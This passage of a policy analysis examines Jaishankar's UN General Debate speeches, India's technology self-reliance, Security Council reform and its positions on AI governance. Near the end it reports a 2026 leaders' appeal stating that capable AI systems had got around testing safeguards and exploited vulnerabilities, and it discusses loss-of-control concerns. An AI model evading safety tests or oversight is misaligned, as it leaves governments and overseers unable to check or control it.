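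Some of these remedies conflict with open access to technology. Someone has to decide which suppliers are trusted, and that will exclude others. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020, and since 2021 it has required telecoms companies to buy new equipment from government-approved sources. There may be good security reasons for both measures, but China could describe them as technology control.

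Self-reliance has a similar problem. India pays companies to manufacture at home, and in 2025 Jaishankar named manufacturing among the fields where self-reliance was already showing results. Such payments are hard to distinguish from non-market practices, except that India's have not yet captured many markets. Self-reliance is also a remedy for large countries, since a country as small as Fiji is not going to build its own chip industry. A self-reliant producer can still cut others off. In July 2023 India, the world's largest rice exporter, banned exports of ordinary white rice to hold down prices at home. Two months later Jaishankar told the General Assembly that markets should not steer food away from the needy.

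India's interests can also conflict with those of the countries it speaks for. US negotiators have promised India lower tariffs than Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, according to *US promises India trade tariff edge over rivals* (Dey, 2026). *Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce export restrictions* (Shalal, 2026) reports that India joined the United States, Japan and Australia in denouncing arbitrary export restrictions at the Quad meeting in Atlanta. The Commerce Department issued its chip rule sixteen days after the meeting.

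Jaishankar gave India's best answer at the New York panel, where he argued that a world with several centres of power has to come from countries "building national capacities", and that some of what they build is "transposable to people who relate", according to Lokmat Times' *Technology, multi-polarity, self-reliance part of one basket* (2025). His example was digital public infrastructure, which he said many societies find more relevant than a European or American model. On this view, each new producer gives other countries another supplier, even if it started out only to protect itself. Buyers can then base their trust on how a supplier behaves, which open-source code helps them check.

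The answer is good for software and ordinary manufacturing. A country that can buy medicines from India as well as China is better off, whatever India's motives. In December 2026 Jaishankar went further and argued that technology now spreads too fast for any country to shape the international order as tightly as before, partly because of open source, according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026). His argument is more convincing for AI models than for the chips they run on. India still buys those chips, though it has a good relationship with the seller, and it has no capacity of its own to share with Brazil or Indonesia.

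## UN reform and what the speeches asked of technology governance

Jaishankar's economic answer to dependence is to have more suppliers. His political answer is a UN in which more countries make the decisions.

### The argument for reform

In 2023, Jaishankar complained that despite all the talk of a rules-based order, "it is still a few nations who shape the agenda". He wanted to ensure that "rule makers do not subjugate rule takers", and said rules work only when they apply equally to all. Earlier in the speech, while discussing the G20 summit, he had said that the days when a few nations set the agenda were "over". The two remarks are consistent if the G20 was an example of what was possible and the UN an example of what was still wrong. He called broad representation a prerequisite for "both effectiveness and credibility".

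In 2024, Jaishankar said the UN had to be "the central platform for finding common ground" but could not be while it remained anachronistic. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193. The Security Council, which can impose binding sanctions and authorise force, still has the five permanent members of 1945 (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and each can veto a decision. The Council has expanded only once, in 1965, when it added four non-permanent seats.

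In 2025 Jaishankar said the UN was "in a state of crisis" and "gridlocked". He blamed resistance to reform and said "the process is being made an obstacle to the outcome". Governments have been negotiating over the Security Council's membership since 2009 without agreeing on a text to negotiate from. He called for more permanent and non-permanent seats and for redress of the "historical injustice" to Africa, which has no permanent seat, and said India was ready for greater responsibilities. The next year's talks also failed to produce concrete results, according to *India's Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, a paper from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN for the session that opened in September 2026.

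The argument is stronger on credibility than on effectiveness. A Council that gives permanent seats to Britain and France but none to Africa, Latin America or India, the world's most populous country, is hard to defend. But the conflicts Jaishankar cited in 2025 were Ukraine and Gaza, where Russia and the United States had blocked the Council with vetoes, and adding members would not take away their veto power. India, Brazil, Germany and Japan, which support one another's bids for permanent seats, have offered not to use a veto at first, but this would only keep the gridlock from getting worse.

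Jaishankar did not apply any of this to AI, though a listener could easily do so. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them. India, by contrast, chaired both the G20 and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, at the time of the 2023 speech, as its Permanent Mission to the UN pointed out that month. The complaint about rule takers therefore fits many of the countries India speaks for better than it fits India.

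### Stated, implied and absent requests

Jaishankar asked for little on technology in the three speeches, and most of what he asked for was economic.

| Request | Status | Basis in the speeches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread production and make supply chains resilient | Stated | 2024, as economic answers to unfair globalisation |
| Trusted digital services and an open-source culture | Stated | 2024, in the same sentence |
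| Use of India's digital public infrastructure by others | Stated, as an offer | 2024 and 2025 |
| Looser controls on technology | Implied | 2025, in a list of economic concerns |
| Responsible use of AI by all states | Implied | 2023, as a G20 result; in 2025 he described only India's approach |
| A say for developing countries in AI rules | Implied | The general argument for UN reform |
| Common rules, testing or standards for AI | Absent | |
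| Support for the UN's agreement and bodies on AI | Absent | |
| Limits on AI weapons | Absent | |
| Safeguards against losing control of AI | Absent | |

Jaishankar does not mention the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text on digital cooperation, in the speeches. Member states adopted it at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, six days before his speech that year. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, they committed to human oversight of AI, to helping developing countries build AI capacity, and to creating two bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also promised to develop open-source software and open AI models, so Jaishankar could have cited the Compact in support of his call for an open-source culture.

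The General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025, according to *The artificial intelligence we want* from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe. The Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but do not make rules. In the Global Dialogue, governments discuss governance with scientists, companies and civil society. The UN launched the Dialogue on 25 September 2025, two days before Jaishankar's speech.

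He could not have mentioned any of these in 2023, because none of them existed. Their omission in 2024 and 2025 is slightly better evidence of low priority, though such short speeches leave out a great deal. San Marino, a country of about 34,000 people, did mention the Panel and the Dialogue on the day Jaishankar spoke in 2025, calling them fundamental to understanding AI and to including everyone in the discussion, according to Digital Watch.

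### Speakers who asked for more

In 2023, Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, devoted much of his speech to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He said its main risks would come from misuse, accidents and "misalignment with human objectives", and that governments had to develop guardrails alongside the technology instead of regulating afterwards. He also promoted the AI Safety Summit that Britain was about to host, as Jaishankar would promote India's summit two years later. Jaishankar gave two watchwords for the Indian summit but, unlike Dowden, did not say what problem it was meant to solve.

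Brazil is the closest comparison, since it too claims to speak for developing countries and wants a permanent seat on the Council. In 2024, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva spoke of an "oligopoly of knowledge" and an "unprecedented concentration" of power in AI companies, mostly in rich countries. He wanted an "emancipatory" AI that reflected the needs of the Global South, and asked for intergovernmental governance of AI with a seat for every state. Jaishankar makes more or less the same argument about concentration and representation, but he did not mention AI when he spoke four days later.

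Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, spoke on the same day as Jaishankar in 2025. He said that AI needed guardrails and that early, inclusive engagement between states was essential. He did not propose a detailed scheme either, but he was asking other governments to engage, while Jaishankar's AI paragraph was about what India would do.

These three countries asked for more than most, so they are not a representative sample of the General Debate. But they show that rich and developing countries, large and small, could ask for more. Brazil's example also makes it hard to argue that an interest in the Global South naturally leads a government to talk about access and not governance.

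### What India asked for elsewhere

India may have left these requests out of the General Debate because it was making them in other UN meetings, often in the same week. A good deal of evidence supports this.

Soon after the 2023 G20 summit, India's UN mission reported that Modi had used the summit to propose a framework for responsible, human-centric AI governance. A year later, five days before Jaishankar's speech, Modi spoke at the Summit of the Future and called for balanced global regulation of technology and for digital governance that left national sovereignty intact. Jaishankar's speechwriter could reasonably have decided that the prime minister had already covered technology. Katju, a former diplomat, noted that both men called that week for international institutions to reflect current realities.

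The evidence for 2025 is even better. On 24 September, three days before Jaishankar's speech, the Security Council held a debate on AI. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, the senior Indian official George (2025) supported collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" the development and use of military AI. He said that India had backed the General Assembly's resolution on military AI the previous December and had developed a framework for evaluating how trustworthy AI is in defence. He also made a demand out of a complaint that Jaishankar only listed: "Access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted."

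The next day, the top official of India's IT ministry spoke at the launch of the Global Dialogue. He called for meaningful participation by the Global South and set out seven principles, including accountability, fairness, safety and "innovation over restraint", according to the National Informatics Centre's *India Highlights Inclusive Approach to AI Governance at UN Headquarters* (which misdates the launch to 27 September). Within three days, India had discussed two of the subjects missing from the speech, AI weapons and the Dialogue, at dedicated meetings.

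India's later statements are more specific about what it wants from the UN bodies. In the June 2026 *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, its UN ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), urged "strict adherence" to the Panel's mandate. He said risks deserved rigorous study but should not become its "sole focus", and he wanted equal attention to how developing countries can benefit. He also asked the Panel to avoid "policy prescription". This is a reasonable request, because a scientific body can lose governments' trust by taking political sides. Following it would also mean that the Panel could report a serious danger without recommending how governments should respond.

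In its priorities paper for the 2026 session, India said it would advocate the "primacy of Member States" in building a framework for AI. The same paper supports the multi-stakeholder model of internet governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with governments. India apparently wants states to have a larger role in AI than in running the internet, though the paper doesn't explain why. It sums up India's approach as MANAV, the Hindi word for "human", which here stands for:

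- Moral and ethical systems
- Accountable governance
- National sovereignty
- Accessible and inclusive
- Valid and legitimate

These are broad themes more than specific requests, and two of them, accountable governance and national sovereignty, could conflict. If one country's AI system causes harm in another, accountable governance might require the first country to let outsiders inspect the system, but that country could refuse on grounds of national sovereignty.

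The explanation therefore accounts for much of what the speeches left out. It doesn't account for the omission of loss of control over AI, which none of these statements addresses directly. It also doesn't explain why other governments, which could use the same specialised meetings, raised AI governance in the General Debate too. Katju offers the plausible reason that General Debate speeches are partly for audiences at home. An Indian voter is more likely to care about Pakistan or farmers' payments than about a UN panel's terms of reference.

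### The September 2026 speech

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders warned in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. Finland and Norway led the appeal, and the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models.

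The next day Jaishankar chaired a meeting of Global South countries and said that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). He urged the countries to use their existing platforms to "highlight the concerns of the Global South". Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) presents these remarks alongside the leaders' appeal, although he may not have been responding to it.

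They are only a partial answer. Countries left out of designing a testing regime have good reason to worry, since expensive tests could keep their developers out of the market and give established companies another advantage. Including these countries would make the rules fairer and probably easier to enforce. But the leaders were worried about AI systems that evade the tests, and a more representative committee would face the same technical problem.

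In his General Debate speech on 26 September, Jaishankar called AI "central to current global conversations" and a "transformational driver" for human empowerment, prosperity and solving problems on the scale of whole populations, according to Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026), an ANI news agency report. He went further than in any of the three earlier speeches by asserting "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system", with its own models and ways of deploying them, consistent with its national goals. He also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South.

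Jaishankar did not say what a right for each nation would require of other nations. It may mean that supplier countries should not withhold the chips or models that others need. This would fit his complaint in the same speech about "a weaponization of everything", which included technology and supply chains, according to IANS's *At UNGA, EAM Jaishankar calls for peace* (2026). It may instead mean that outsiders should not tell a country how to regulate or use its AI, which would fit the "national sovereignty" in MANAV. He may well have meant both. The difference matters because a country can want to buy chips freely while accepting international safety tests, or the reverse.

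The right he claimed can coexist with common rules. Every country may run an airline, but those that fly abroad still accept international safety standards. Other speakers that week wanted similar standards for AI. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, urged common safety requirements for the most capable models, and Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that national laws alone could not regulate a technology that crosses every border, according to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). Belize is a small developing country, so rich countries were not alone in asking for international rules. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, took a position closer to India's, saying that the Global South could not become "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions.

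Jaishankar also warned that "misuse of AI is sharpening bias, and diluting mutual respect." Just before this, he said that technology, once meant to bring hope, had become a source of anxiety. He had used almost the same line about technology in general in 2024, so he now had AI in mind for at least part of that anxiety. By "bias" he may have meant prejudice against countries and cultures, rather than the usual concern that an algorithm will treat job or loan applicants unfairly. His references elsewhere in the speech to respect between nations and a "cultural rebalancing" suggest this reading. If it is right, national models are part of the remedy, because a model built abroad may reflect its makers' view of India.

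He also discussed military risks that week, at a separate meeting on AI and maritime security that he chaired with Greece's foreign minister. He said that growing autonomy at sea raised questions of "attribution, accountability & escalation" and left people less time to decide, according to IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026). A navy attacked by an unmanned vessel, for example, might have to respond before it knew who had sent the vessel or whether anyone had ordered the attack. He wanted more transparency and confidence-building between states, under existing international law. These remarks are much more concrete than the warning about bias and support the view that India keeps its detailed requests for specialised meetings.

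### Whether Council reform would change AI governance

In the 2026 speech Jaishankar again called for wider consultation and said the case for reforming multilateral institutions was growing stronger. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) found no specific reform proposal in the remarks it covered. India has long demanded a larger Security Council, but an obvious objection to offering that as a remedy for AI is that the Council doesn't run the UN's work on AI. All 193 member states can take part in the Global Dialogue. Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, said its objective was to give every country, "large and small", a voice. A permanent Council seat for India would not change who speaks in the Dialogue or affect American chip licences.

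India's conduct supports the objection. At the Council's 2025 debate on AI, George said arms control should be discussed inclusively "within the appropriate forums" and pointed to the Disarmament Commission and the General Assembly, where every state has a seat.

India can reply that it wants more than a larger Council. In July 2026, Parvathaneni also asked for a revitalised General Assembly and a stronger role for the Economic and Social Council, the UN body that coordinates work on development (*Informal meeting of the General Assembly*, 2026). Both could matter for AI, particularly for funding. At a UN discussion of voluntary finance for AI in poorer countries, an Indian speaker said there was "no better framework multilaterally" and asked for computing power, data, skills and safety to reach every country (Permanent Mission of India to the UN). A country with none of these gains much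 less from a voice in the Dialogue. But by replying this way, India gives up the claim that Council reform itself is what AI governance needs.

The best argument for Council reform is that the Council might one day have to enforce the rules of an institution like the one the 21 leaders suggested. If governments modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, its governing board would report serious violations to the Security Council, as the nuclear agency's does. The Council would then decide whether to act against a country that refused tests or hid a dangerous system. The five permanent members, which include the two leading AI powers, could veto action against themselves. India would have a strong case that countries subject to such rules should help enforce them, though new seats would not remove the existing vetoes.

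That defence depends on an international body with real powers over national AI programmes. India has not asked for one in the General Debate and would probably be wary of one, since it has asked that the Panel avoid prescribing policy and that member states keep primacy.
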